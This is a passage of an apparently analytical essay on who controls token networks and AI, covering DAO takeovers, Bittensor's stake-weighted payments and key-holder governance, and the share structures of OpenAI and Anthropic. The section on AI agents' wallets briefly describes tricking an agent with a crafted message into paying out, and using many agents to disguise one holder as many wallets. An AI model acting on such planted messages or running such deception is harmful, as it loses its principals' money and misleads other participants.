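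Sun and the Beanstalk attacker both relied on other people's tokens. The exchanges' customers bore the risk of Sun's takeover but had no say in how the exchanges voted. Public pressure could still work on Huobi and Binance because they had reputations and customers to lose, but an anonymous lender or borrower has less reason to give in to it.

A delay before a decision takes effect gives the losing side time to respond. Compound used that time to bargain, but Beanstalk's members had no time to respond. Pahari and colleagues found that 9 of the 24 DAOs that vote on the blockchain carry out decisions immediately. They also found that seven DAOs, including Uniswap and Gitcoin, share three weaknesses with Compound: anyone can buy votes on the market, nothing prevents a last-minute surge, and nobody can cancel a malicious proposal. Their sources are mostly from 2024, so some of the seven may have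 changed their rules since.

When takeovers failed, it was often because a few trusted people could overrule the vote. Pahari and colleagues count ten attempts to take over a DAO by acquiring tokens. Five failed, and in each of those somebody had the power to block the proposal. At the lender Venus in 2021, for example, a proposal's author had promised supporters $29 million in tokens, and the developers cancelled the proposal after it had passed.

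The people who can stop a raid on a treasury can also obstruct ordinary token holders. In July 2022, the team behind Yam Finance cancelled a malicious proposal to take its $3.1 million treasury. A few days earlier, Yam's holders had voted to let people exchange each token, then trading at 11 cents, for a share of the treasury worth 25 cents. The team called for another vote, and holders had to wait several months for the right to redeem their tokens.

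Most of these takeovers did not lead to entrenchment. The attackers at Beanstalk and Build Finance wanted money, and they wrecked the organisations they controlled to get it. Sun wanted lasting control and got it, but he couldn't stop his opponents from leaving.

### Could people leave a data centre?

Hive was possible because most of what people valued about Steem could be copied. The new network could start with Steem's posts, software and account balances, and the operators who joined could bring their own servers. Copying Compound would have been much less useful. Its customers deposit assets such as digital dollars, and their issuers will not honour the same dollar on two blockchains. Compound's depositors can protect themselves only by withdrawing before a harmful decision takes effect.

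Even where copying works, it divides users and developers between two networks. Han, Lee and Li cite an argument by the economists Benito Arruñada and Luis Garicano that the threat of a split stops powerful participants from exploiting the others, for example by raising fees. The threat also makes it harder to agree on improvements.

A data centre would be harder still to leave. Suppose token holders jointly control a building with 10,000 AI chips, and a large holder wins a vote to reserve the chips for her own company. The others could copy the ledger and the software within days, along with any models whose files they had. They could list themselves as the building's owners in the new ledger, but a court would look at the legal title, and the power company would keep supplying whoever held the contract. The people who left would need other chips, which might be easy to find when there is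 spare capacity but very hard when large buyers have already reserved it.

The result could be different if the network's members each owned some of the chips and kept them at home or in their own facilities. They could then switch their machines to a copy of the network, as Steem's operators could with their servers. The large token holder would keep her own chips, but her votes would not give her control of anyone else's.

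Members who can't take the resource with them might take their share of its value instead. In 2023, after pressure from activist investors, the association behind the DAO software project Aragon announced that it would use most of its treasury, which had grown to over $200 million, to buy back holders' tokens at a fixed rate. This was easy because it could pay them in Ether, Ethereum's currency. Paying off the members of a token-run data centre would require selling it or borrowing against it, and the most likely buyer might be the large holder they were trying to escape. They would also leave with money but no computing power, which would be a bad trade if most income comes from computing power.

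### The cases nobody reports

Feichtinger and colleagues found their 28 incidents by searching papers, audits, news reports, blogs and tweets, and by talking to experts. That is a sensible way to learn how attacks work, but not for estimating how often large holders capture a DAO, because the catalogue includes only incidents that somebody noticed and thought worth describing. The five failures out of ten therefore don't mean that a takeover has a 50% chance of success, especially since many failed attempts may have gone unnoticed.

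Quiet influence is even less likely to be counted. A founder who already has most of the votes doesn't need to stage a takeover. Only 4 of the 28 incidents involved bribery, but a successful secret bribe would leave little evidence. Steem's top witnesses and the large holders who elected them were already doing business with each other in 2019, but the network became famous for a takeover only when an outsider removed the witnesses.

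## AI networks and AI agents financed by tokens

Some token networks already run on chips that their members own. The largest in AI by market value is Bittensor, which pays people in its token, TAO, to run AI models on their own machines. According to Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing*, Bittensor's developers argue that a handful of corporations build the leading models, so the models reflect those corporations' values and interests. The developers want to offer an alternative, as Bitcoin did to government-issued money.

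*Counterweights and Complementarities* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI tends towards centralisation because only very rich organisations can afford enough data and computing power. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost more than $100 million. A blockchain network could spread training over many people's computers, sell computing time to developers in small amounts, and let people pool their data and decide together how others may use it. No single company would then hold everything needed to build a model. Grayscale's *Bittensor on the Eve of the First Halving* makes a similar case for "open ownership", though the asset manager was preparing a trust for investing in TAO, Bittensor's token.

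The advocates have some evidence that this can work. Covenant AI, until recently one of Bittensor's leading teams, trained a 72-billion-parameter language model over the internet, using computers whose owners needed no advance approval to take part. Bittensor also launched without reserving any tokens for founders or investors. But Li and colleagues concede that using a blockchain doesn't guarantee decentralisation, which depends on how people design and govern the network.

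### How Bittensor pays for AI work

Bittensor consists of subnets, each a market for one kind of work, such as answering prompts or generating images. Miners run the models, and validators send them tasks and score the answers. Whoever creates a subnet decides what its miners must do and how its validators test them. Other token holders can stake TAO behind a validator and receive part of its earnings.

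About every 72 minutes, the network combines the scores and pays out new tokens. Miners get 41%, validators and their backers 41%, and the subnet's owner 18%.

A validator's scores count in proportion to its stake. To limit inflated scores, the network caps the scores each miner receives at the highest level that validators with at least half of the stake support. If validators with 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake give a miner 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the network cuts the 0.9 to 0.6 because only 40% of the stake supports a score above 0.6. The miner's combined score is then 0.575, and its pay depends on how that compares with other miners' scores. Validators earn more if they have a larger stake and less if their scores differ from the consensus.

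The same rule lets anyone with more than half of the stake decide who gets paid. If a validator with 51% gives a miner zero, no higher score has enough support, so the miner earns nothing even if every other validator gives it the top score. The validator can also give its own miners the top score, and the other validators can't reduce it.

Paying miners should spread ownership over time. In a network that pays all its new tokens to stakers, each staker's expected share stays the same, but here 59% of new tokens go to miners and subnet owners. If stakers began with every token and the supply grew by 10% a year, they would hold about 64% after ten years, provided they did no mining, owned no subnets and bought no tokens. But miners have to pay for chips and electricity, and large holders can buy the tokens they sell to cover those costs.

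### Stake and rewards before the redesign

Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, measured how this worked in practice. They collected 6,664,830 daily records from all 64 subnets between March 2023 and February 2025, covering 121,567 wallets. They work for FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI, which gives them some interest in finding fault, although they used blockchain data that others can check. Their results for the median subnet were:

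| | Stake | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 1% of all wallets | 90% | 24% |
| Share of the top 1% of validators | 66% | 69% |
| Gini coefficient among miners | 0.995 | 0.50 |
| Gini coefficient among validators | 0.98 | 0.98 |

In all but three subnets, the top 1% of wallets held at least half of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, under 1% of wallets together held a majority. Miners' pay was much less concentrated than validators' pay, so the 24% figure does not show how much of the validators' income went to a few of them.

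The wallet percentages overstate how concentrated control was. Most wallets belonged to miners, many of whom had almost no stake, and a subnet with 2,000 wallets has 20 in its top 1%. On the sum-of-squares measure that Han and colleagues used for votes, the median subnet's stake scored 0.089, about the same as if eleven people had held equal stakes. That is below 0.15, the threshold for a moderately concentrated market in the American antitrust guidelines they quote. Eleven people can still collude quite easily, though. Lui and Sun left delegation for future research, so their figures don't show how much of a large validator's stake belonged to other people.

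Stake predicted rewards much better than performance did. For validators, the correlation with reward was about 0.80 to 0.95 for stake and about 0.50 for performance. For miners, it was 0.50 to 0.80 for stake and 0.10 to 0.30 for performance. A miner's stake was almost unrelated to its performance.

Lui and Sun conclude that Bittensor rewards wealth more than quality, but their evidence for this is weaker than the correlations suggest. The network pays validators according to stake by design, but its formula for miners' pay uses the validators' stakes, not the miner's own. Miners who earn a lot may keep more tokens staked, so their high rewards could explain their high stake. The performance measures also don't directly test the quality of the AI's answers, because a validator scores well by staying close to the stake-weighted consensus, and a miner by getting scores that validators agree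 on.

Concentration was lower in subnets with more wallets (a correlation of −0.67) and in older ones (−0.59). It levelled off at 0.08 after about six months, as if about twelve holders had equal shares. This is more encouraging than Sharma and colleagues' finding that voting became more concentrated in most finance and infrastructure DAOs. But Lui and Sun compared subnets of different ages, and the older ones may have differed in other ways.

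### A cap on large stakes

Lui and Sun simulated a rule that ignores any part of a wallet's stake above the 88th percentile. The median share of wallets needed for a majority rose from 1–2% to about 20%, and the result was similar with daily, weekly and monthly data. Gentler rules, such as counting only the square root or the logarithm of each stake, doubled or tripled the share. Lui and Sun put the cap's penalty on large holders at 22%, which they consider acceptable.

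The simulation assumes that large holders don't react. With a cap of 100 tokens, someone with 10,000 tokens in one wallet would lose 99% of her voting weight, but she could get it all back by splitting the tokens among 100 wallets. Lui and Sun didn't test this. Splitting them would take some effort on Bittensor, because a subnet has room for only 256 miners and validators and she would have to win and keep many of those places.

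They also tried paying miners more for high performance scores. Small bonuses hardly changed the correlations. Basing miners' pay entirely on those scores raised the correlation between performance and reward by up to 0.36 and nearly eliminated the link with stake. Paying them this way would also give miners and validators more reason to trade favourable scores.

### After the redesign

On 13 February 2025, the day after Lui and Sun's data end, Bittensor changed how it divides new tokens between subnets. Until then, the 64 largest validators had voted on the split. Gaspar (2026) explains in *State of Bittensor* that a far smaller group effectively controlled the result because votes were weighted by stake.

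Each subnet now has its own token, which people buy by putting TAO into a pool. At first, subnets with higher token prices received more new TAO. From November 2025 the network rewarded inflows of TAO instead, and in July 2026 it went back to using prices, according to the release notes from Bittensor (2026). In August, another upgrade changed how validators support subnets, according to an announcement by the validator company xTAO (2026).

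The redesign replaced a committee with a market, but having capital was still an advantage. Maymin (2026) points out in *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* that under the first two rules, subnets that attracted more capital also received more new tokens, which could attract still more capital.

Small subnets have an advantage that works against this. If people stake newly issued tokens back into a subnet's pool, its price rises by roughly twice the new TAO divided by the TAO already there. Ten TAO raises the price by about 2% in a pool of 1,000 and 0.2% in a pool of 10,000. Maymin found that the smallest third of subnets outperformed the largest third by about one percentage point a day. Big investors couldn't profit much from this, because trading costs exceeded the extra return with $100,000 invested. Maymin co-owns a project on Bittensor, but his explanation follows from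 how the pools set prices.

Value may have become less concentrated across subnets. The Block cited an investor's report that the top fifth of subnets had over 55% of the total value, a smaller share than before. But Gaspar found that in many subnets, 20 to 50 holders had most of the circulating tokens. He works for a trading firm and owns the company that supplied some of his data. His figures aren't comparable with Lui and Sun's, so they don't show whether ownership became more or less concentrated after the redesign.

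In May 2026, about half of all TAO was staked on Bittensor's "root" network, which earns income from every subnet. Another 21% was staked directly in subnets. The exchange Kraken was the second-largest validator on root, probably because it stakes its customers' tokens. Exchanges that held customers' tokens also decided the fight over Steem.

Gaspar's findings about miners are worse for the advocates' case. In April 2026, 67 of the 128 subnets were destroying at least 99% of the tokens set aside for miners, and only 20 destroyed none. Destroying tokens supports a subnet's token price because miners have fewer to sell. But if half of the subnets pay miners almost nothing, the 41% share is a poor guide to how much AI workers earn.

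Bittensor's customers cover very little of the network's cost. At March 2026 prices, Bittensor was issuing about $1.2 million of new tokens a day, or roughly $440 million a year, while Gaspar put the network's annual revenue at just over $17 million. Existing holders finance most of the network by accepting dilution, presumably because they expect TAO to become more valuable. If they lose confidence, the token's price falls, and so does the value of what the network pays its contributors.

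### Who can change Bittensor's rules

A majority of a subnet's stake is not enough to change Bittensor itself. According to Bittensor's *Governance* (2026), three keys control upgrades, and token holders have no vote. Any two of the three key holders can upgrade or pause the network. Blockworks describes them as employees of the Opentensor Foundation, which hasn't disclosed their names. Another organisation, the Rao Foundation, runs the computers that add blocks to the ledger. Lui and Sun compare a majority of stake to a majority of Bitcoin's computing power, which can reverse transactions, but on Bittensor only approved computers can add blocks.

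Large token holders used to have more say in Bittensor's governance. Under the rules in Bittensor's *Governance* (2024), the key holders' proposals needed approval from more than half of a Senate made up of the validators with the most stake. Developers have since removed the Senate from the software.

Bittensor's developers say the foundation kept control to protect the project and keep it working, and that they intend to hand it over in stages. Their concern is reasonable, since the network is young and its users keep finding ways to exploit the payment rules. But whoever can quickly change those rules can also decide who gets paid. After one overhaul in 2026, a validator or the key holders could cut payments to a subnet they believed was faking its work, according to TAO Daily's *TaoFlow Is Gone as Bittensor Ships Its Biggest Emission Mechanism Overhaul Yet*.

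Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) describes the intended replacement, which was not yet running in early August. A selected group of up to 20 people could make proposals, and two of three gatekeepers would have to approve each one. Up to 32 reviewers, half chosen by stake and half from the owners of the highest-priced subnets, would then have one to two days to object. The proposal would take effect unless at least 51% of them voted no.

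This would add a real check on the key holders, but ordinary token holders still wouldn't vote. They could influence who is selected as a reviewer only by choosing where to put their tokens, and large holders would have much more influence. In May 2026, Gaspar reported that the network was aiming for fully decentralised governance by the end of the year. A roadmap that co-founder Jacob Steeves published in June gave a target of around December 2027.

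### Covenant's departure

Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, when its three subnets were among the 15 most valuable. Its founder, Sam Dare, called the network "decentralisation theatre" and accused Steeves of having far too much control. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* reported Covenant's complaints that it had lost token payments and moderation rights, and that visible token sales had put it under economic pressure during the dispute. It found no independent confirmation of these claims.

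Gaspar thinks Steeves answered many of the accusations and says Covenant may have wanted to start its own venture. Steeves had stepped down as head of the Opentensor Foundation two months earlier. The key holders could have changed Covenant's payments without a vote, which makes the main accusation plausible but doesn't prove that Steeves ordered anything.

Covenant could leave with its team and expertise, although Gaspar notes that its possibly anonymous miners might have been hard to move. TAO fell by 24% within hours. Covenant sold all its subnet tokens, and their prices fell by as much as 40%, which hurt its investors. A successful team therefore has much more bargaining power than a small token holder, who can sell her tokens but can't take any of the network with her.

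In July 2026 Bittensor began tying ownership of a subnet to locked tokens. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* describes a plan to allow takeovers of subnets more than a year old at 10% "conviction", a measure based on locked tokens. The key holders would have to switch takeovers on separately. The rule could protect investors from an owner who sells out and leaves. But if 20 to 50 people hold most of a subnet's tokens, several of them may be able to reach 10%.

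### Who commands an AI agent's wallet?

People can also put money in a wallet controlled by an individual AI agent, whose software uses the wallet's key to trade, pay bills or run a treasury. Even if the money is called the agent's, other people may be able to spend it.

Suppose a developer launches an agent with $2 million and sells tokens in it to 5,000 people. Control could take several forms:

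| Arrangement | Who can direct the spending | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has a copy of the key | The developer | The developer |
| Secure hardware hides the key, but the developer can edit the agent's instructions | The developer, through the agent | The developer or the server's owner |
| A program releases money only after a token vote | Whoever wins the vote | Enough opposing voters |
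| Secure hardware hides the key and nobody can edit the instructions | Nobody directly | The server's owner or the model's provider |

In the first two cases, token holders may share in the profits, but they depend on the developer much as TAO holders depend on the three key holders. Voting gives them control only if the developer can't replace the program that counts the votes. Even then, a large holder may win if turnout is low.

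The last arrangement protects the money from a dishonest developer, but it also means no developer can fix a mistake. If the agent reads messages or market news, someone could still write a message that tricks it into making a payment. The server's owner could turn the agent off but not recover the money, and if no other copy of the key existed, nobody could move the $2 million.

### What many agents add to money

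If two investors have $10 million each and one also commands a thousand agents, the agents don't give her any more votes in a DAO where each token counts once. But they can read every proposal in hundreds of DAOs and look for votes that few other people have noticed. They could also watch constantly for lapses of attention like the one at Build Finance.

Agents also make it easier for one person to look like many. Someone with 10,000 tokens could get around a cap of 100 per wallet by splitting them across 100 wallets, but making those wallets seem to belong to different people is tedious by hand. Agents could do it by trading at different times, writing different forum posts and doing real work as miners. On Bittensor, the same person's validators could also give those miners high scores. A July 2026 upgrade requires miners to put up collateral when they register, which makes each extra identity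 more expensive but doesn't reveal who owns it.

A wealthy person can hire people to do much of what AI agents do, but employees may leak the plan or ask for a share. An owner of agents can also enter a new market without first recruiting a team. These advantages shrink if everyone else can hire similar agents, including small token holders who use AI programs to vote for them.

A thousand agents built on the same model may share the same weaknesses, so a message that tricks one into giving away its money might work on all of them. If whoever controls the agents rents them, the provider could also cut them all off at once.

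## Who owns the AI companies and the computing power

Most people who use AI agents rent them from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and both rent much of their computing power from larger companies. A few boards of directors can therefore change what a very large number of agents do. The people who choose the directors often do not own most of the shares.

| | Largest stakes | Who chooses the board |
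|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg about 13.5%, other investors the rest | Zuckerberg |
| Alphabet, 2025 | Larry Page and Sergey Brin about 6%, other investors the rest | Page and Brin |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Microsoft 27%, OpenAI Foundation 26% | OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4%, seven founders about 13% | A trust chooses four directors, and the founders can choose the other three |

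Meta has dual-class shares. In spring 2025, nearly all of Zuckerberg's shares carried ten votes each, while nearly everyone else's carried one. He therefore had 61% of the votes with only 13.5% of the shares, and could elect every director.

Google's founders, Page and Brin, had just over half of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet can issue non-voting shares to pay staff or raise money without weakening the founders' control. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which includes the AI developer xAI. Investors in SpaceX's June 2026 share offering paid $85.7 billion for about 5% of the company, based on figures in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

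Founders now get this kind of deal much more often than they used to. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter. In 2025, 41% of companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Ritter also found that dual-class technology companies beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while single-class ones trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't show that founder control makes a company more successful, because founders can demand the most control when investors are most eager to buy, so the most promising companies may be more likely to have dual-class shares.

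### OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and reorganised its business in October 2025 as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control through its right to appoint the board. As Pritchard (2026) points out in *Who Owns ChatGPT?*, Microsoft does not have this right, even though its 27% stake is slightly larger than the Foundation's 26%.

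Both percentages are probably too high now. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. If that valuation included the new money and the Foundation bought no shares, its stake would have fallen from 26% to about 22%. The Foundation would then receive a smaller share of any future profit but could still appoint the directors.

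EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the Foundation held $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares at the end of 2025. It gave away about $41 million that year, or roughly 0.025% of those holdings. To give away much more, it would probably have to sell some of its shares or borrow against them.

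OpenAI's most recent funding round, in November 2026, valued it at $1.25 trillion. CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* names SoftBank and MGX, an Emirati investment company, as participants. Інше ТВ's *ШІ-гіганта OpenAI оцінили у $1,25 трлн* (2026) adds several others, including the asset manager T. Rowe Price and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which was also Uniswap's largest voter.

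These accounts rely on unnamed sources, and some of CNA's were investors, who benefit if others think the company is valuable. But the same investors said OpenAI had first sought a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which is not flattering to the company. More reliable figures may not be available until OpenAI's own share offering, which Interfax-Ukraine reports is expected in 2027.

### Anthropic

Much more is known about Anthropic, because it had to publish its finances and voting rules before it could sell shares to the public. It filed Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November. The company has five classes of shares, of which the public can buy one:

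| Class | Who holds it | Vote | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, together at most 49.9% | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company formed by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
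| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |

#### The founders' share

Class F consists of a single share. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so any four of them can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. If they can't reach a majority, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they generally won't be able to affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

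The founders also own ordinary shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million for each of them at the end of September, including some options and shares they haven't yet received. At the offer price of $83, each founder's shares are worth about $20 billion. The founders' combined total is about 1.7 billion shares, or roughly 13% of the company.

Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of this fortune. If all seven did so, they would own less than 3% of Anthropic and still cast 50.1% of the votes. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over the Class F vote. Anthropic's founders don't need to buy votes, unlike the small group in the suspected loop, and a much richer investor couldn't buy the founders' votes on the stock market.

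That prevents a takeover like Justin Sun's at Steem, but it also means ordinary shareholders can't remove founders who run the company badly. Long token lock-ups involve the same trade-off, except that newcomers can at least buy and lock up tokens, while they can't buy Class F shares.

The founders' control ends when the share disappears, which happens once the founders' company has included fewer than three of the seven for 90 days. All seven still work at Anthropic, so this could take decades.

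#### The trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to give outsiders with no financial stake a say in whether Anthropic keeps to its public purpose. In October 2026, four of its five seats were filled. The trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

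Anthropic's trustees choose a majority of the board but can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, so they would have to elect directors willing to do it, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He thinks the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as they hold the Class F share, and the trust will run it after enough of them leave.

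Once the founders' share is gone, Anthropic's board will split into three groups of similar size, with one group elected each year for a three-year term. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that companies once commonly used this arrangement to deter hostile takeovers. A buyer who won every seat up for election in one year would still have only about a third of the board. Large American companies now mostly elect all directors every year, which makes it easier for shareholders to change a company's direction.

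#### What the public bought

Anthropic sold about 980 million shares for $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, but those shares made up only about 7% of the company. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for ordinary individual investors, which is at most 1.5% of the company.

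The offering still helped outsiders who didn't buy shares. They previously had to piece together Anthropic's ownership from news reports, but its accounts, contracts and voting rules are now public. These documents are less detailed than a DAO's ledger. For example, Anthropic usually doesn't have to name shareholders who own less than 5%.

### The companies that supply the computing power

Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic but have no votes. They can still influence it because they rent it chips, sell its models to their own customers and compete with it. Lichtenberg (2026) describes the terms in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*.

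However much computing power it uses, Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, and Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's total commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power and related infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion. At that rate, the payments due in the next year would take slightly more than all of its revenue, and all the payments together would take about thirteen years of revenue. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised $107.3 billion in November, so it isn't about to run out of money. But it has to keep growing quickly to afford the computing power it has ordered, and much of what its customers pay will go to the companies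 that supply it.

Anthropic warns investors that the cloud companies supplying it may put their own needs first, or those of other customers, including Anthropic's competitors in which they have invested. The start-up panellist in Saeri and colleagues' survey made a similar complaint.

Anthropic depends on the same companies to reach its customers. Businesses can buy its model, Claude, through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and these sales rose from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to about 44% in the first nine months of 2026. The cloud company keeps a fee and can see the prices and terms. Amazon and Google could use what they learn to improve or price their own models, Nova and Gemini. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into these partnerships when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, said the companies' stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators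 had worried about.

Amazon and Google could put only limited pressure on Anthropic. Anthropic buys from several clouds and could move some of its work if one treated it badly, provided another had room. A supplier that did so would also lose a good customer and damage its own investment. Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $161 billion at the offer price, so a 10% fall in Anthropic's value would cost Amazon about $16 billion. As in Han and colleagues' model of DAOs, a large holder has less reason to do harm when it would bear more of the damage. But Amazon bears only 14.6% of any loss in Anthropic's value, and might accept its share if its own AI business gained more.

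Amazon's stake in Anthropic may also grow, because Amazon holds notes that it can convert into shares while its stake is no more than 12%. Amazon could have waived that cap for the share offering but chose not to. Full conversion would give it 23.6% of the company. These shares carry no votes while Amazon keeps them, but they generally become ordinary Class A shares if an unrelated buyer acquires them.

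#### Further up the supply chain

Cloud companies depend in turn on a small number of chip companies. The study of chokepoints described earlier found that concentration increases further up the supply chain from the models. Consistent with that pattern, the buyers of the $26 billion of shares that Anthropic sold privately alongside the offering included Google, Microsoft, the chip designers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, the memory maker Micron, and TSMC, which manufactures most of the world's advanced chips.

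This makes the valuations harder to interpret. A chip company that invests $1 billion in an AI developer may get some of it back as orders, so it can afford to pay more for the shares than an investor who sells nothing to the developer. Much of the profit that the cloud companies report comes from increases in the value of their stakes in AI developers. Between January and September 2026, Amazon reported gains of $62.9 billion on its private holdings, chiefly its Anthropic stock, and Google's parent has reported an unrealised gain of $117 billion on its stake.

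The public offering was a better test, because most of its buyers had no chips to sell. They paid $83 a share, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and the first trade was at $111.50. That price valued Anthropic at over $2 trillion, including shares that people have rights to but don't yet hold. Weeks earlier, some investors had valued it at about $1.5 trillion. These figures are an imperfect measure of the power of Anthropic's owners, because they can change by a third in a day while the owners' votes stay the same.

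### Who gets to use the models

Use of AI is spread much more widely than ownership. ChatGPT had about 100 million paying users in late 2026, which OpenAI told investors was 8.5% of its weekly users. That implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users, more than 90% of whom paid nothing. OpenAI supplied these figures while raising money, so it had a strong incentive to present them favorably.

Spending is less evenly spread. According to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, five customers provided 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or more than $1.6 billion each on average. Only 250 customers were spending over $10 million a year. Unlike a person with a $20 subscription, who can only cancel, a customer that large can negotiate prices and may get early access or extra capacity, and Anthropic would think carefully before upsetting it.

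Paying more or owning shares doesn't guarantee access to the best model. In 2026 some developers released their strongest models to the public with certain capabilities restricted and gave the full versions only to selected users. Owning a billion dollars of shares doesn't entitle an investor to the full version, and a security team with no shares may get it. The developer's managers decide who gets access, and they answer to the board.

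There can be good reasons to limit who can use a powerful model. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help a bank repair its systems or help a criminal break into them, so giving it to defenders first may prevent a lot of damage. But this also lets a small group decide which companies and governments get an advantage, and those turned down may have no way to appeal. If the strongest models eventually do most of the valuable work, choosing who can use them could matter more than choosing who receives the dividends.

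### Does competition spread control?

The strongest evidence against entrenchment is that the leading companies keep changing. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 to start a rival, and five years later its revenue had caught up with that of OpenAI, which had the best-known product in the industry. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion and OpenAI's was about $10 billion, though the gap may be smaller than it looks because companies can count sales through cloud marketplaces in different ways.

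Anthropic's lead isn't secure either. Mowshowitz thinks it struggled against OpenAI that quarter because users disliked several of Anthropic's models and OpenAI's new one, Astra, was impressive. OpenAI's revenue grew about 50% from the previous quarter, and Anthropic's grew 47%. If customers switch this readily, neither company can treat them very badly for long.

This rivalry limits what any one developer can do, but it has less effect on the companies that fund and supply developers. Google sells its own models, rents chips to Anthropic and owns 13.4% of it, so it profits whether Gemini or Claude wins. A new leader would still need huge amounts of computing power and would probably rent it from the same few suppliers. Its founders might also keep control through special shares, as investors have repeatedly allowed. Customers who switched to the new leader would then gain no say in its decisions.

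The developers also have not yet shown that they can consistently make a profit. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, more than its revenue. That loss excludes $2.6 billion of shares it gave to employees. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but had an operating loss of $567 million in the third. So the first step in the loop, from AI resources to income, is still uncertain for these two companies. It is much less uncertain for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which have large profits from other businesses.

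#### Pension funds and small investors

Many people probably own a little of these companies without ever having chosen to buy AI shares. T. Rowe Price manages retirement savings, and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* lists GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, among Anthropic's investors. Anthropic could join the Nasdaq-100, a list of large companies that many funds copy, after 15 trading days, and those funds would then have to buy its shares for their savers. OpenAI was working with banks in November to raise money from individuals.

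All this spreads some of the income, though unevenly, because rich households own most of the shares, and it does almost nothing to spread control. Fund managers usually vote their savers' shares. At Anthropic, even if every fund and every individual voted the same way, the founders could still outvote them.

#### Cheaper models and open weights

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen quickly, which lets more people use it. But a lower price helps everyone in proportion to what they can spend. If an agent's work becomes ten times cheaper, a person with $100 and a company with $100 million can each buy ten times as much, so the company can still buy a million times as much as the person. Small users gain most where a little AI is enough, such as checking a contract or reading a DAO's proposals before a vote.

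Open-weight models do more to spread control. Their developers publish the files that make up the model, so anyone with suitable computers can run it, change it and keep using it even if the developer stops supporting it or goes out of business. If a company runs one on its own machines, the boards of Anthropic and OpenAI can't cut off its agents. Open-weight models have tended to trail the best closed models by months.

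A delay of a few months could matter a great deal in a contest such as trading or cyberattack, where the side with the better model may win before the other catches up, though it matters little to a hospital that wants help with paperwork. Open-weight developers can also stop releasing their best models, since a licence for one model gives users no right to the next.

Running the files also requires chips. A laptop may be enough for a small model, but someone who wants a thousand agents working all day on a large one will need a data centre or a cloud account. If that account is with Amazon or Google, the user controls the model but can still lose access to the machines it runs on.

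## Whether wealth becomes political power

An AI company's founders may be able to outvote every other shareholder, but a government can still tax the company, break it up or seize its data centres. The founders therefore need the government to support them, or at least leave them alone. Whether they get this depends partly on why governments pay attention to anyone else.

In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson offered one explanation of why elites extend the vote. In their model, a rich elite rules a poorer majority that can occasionally threaten a revolution, for instance during a recession. The elite could promise to share its wealth, but the majority knows it would have no reason to keep the promise once the danger had passed. Extending the vote is more convincing because it lets the majority tax the rich in later years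 too. In Trammell and Patel's summary, industrialisation spread democracy by giving economic power to large numbers of workers who could easily organise.

The elite may later try to end democracy with a coup. In the model, a coup is more tempting when it costs little to carry out and when inequality is high, because voters then demand heavier taxes. AI might lower the cost by replacing the people whose help a coup requires, and might raise inequality by moving income from workers to the owners of capital.

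### If rulers stop needing workers

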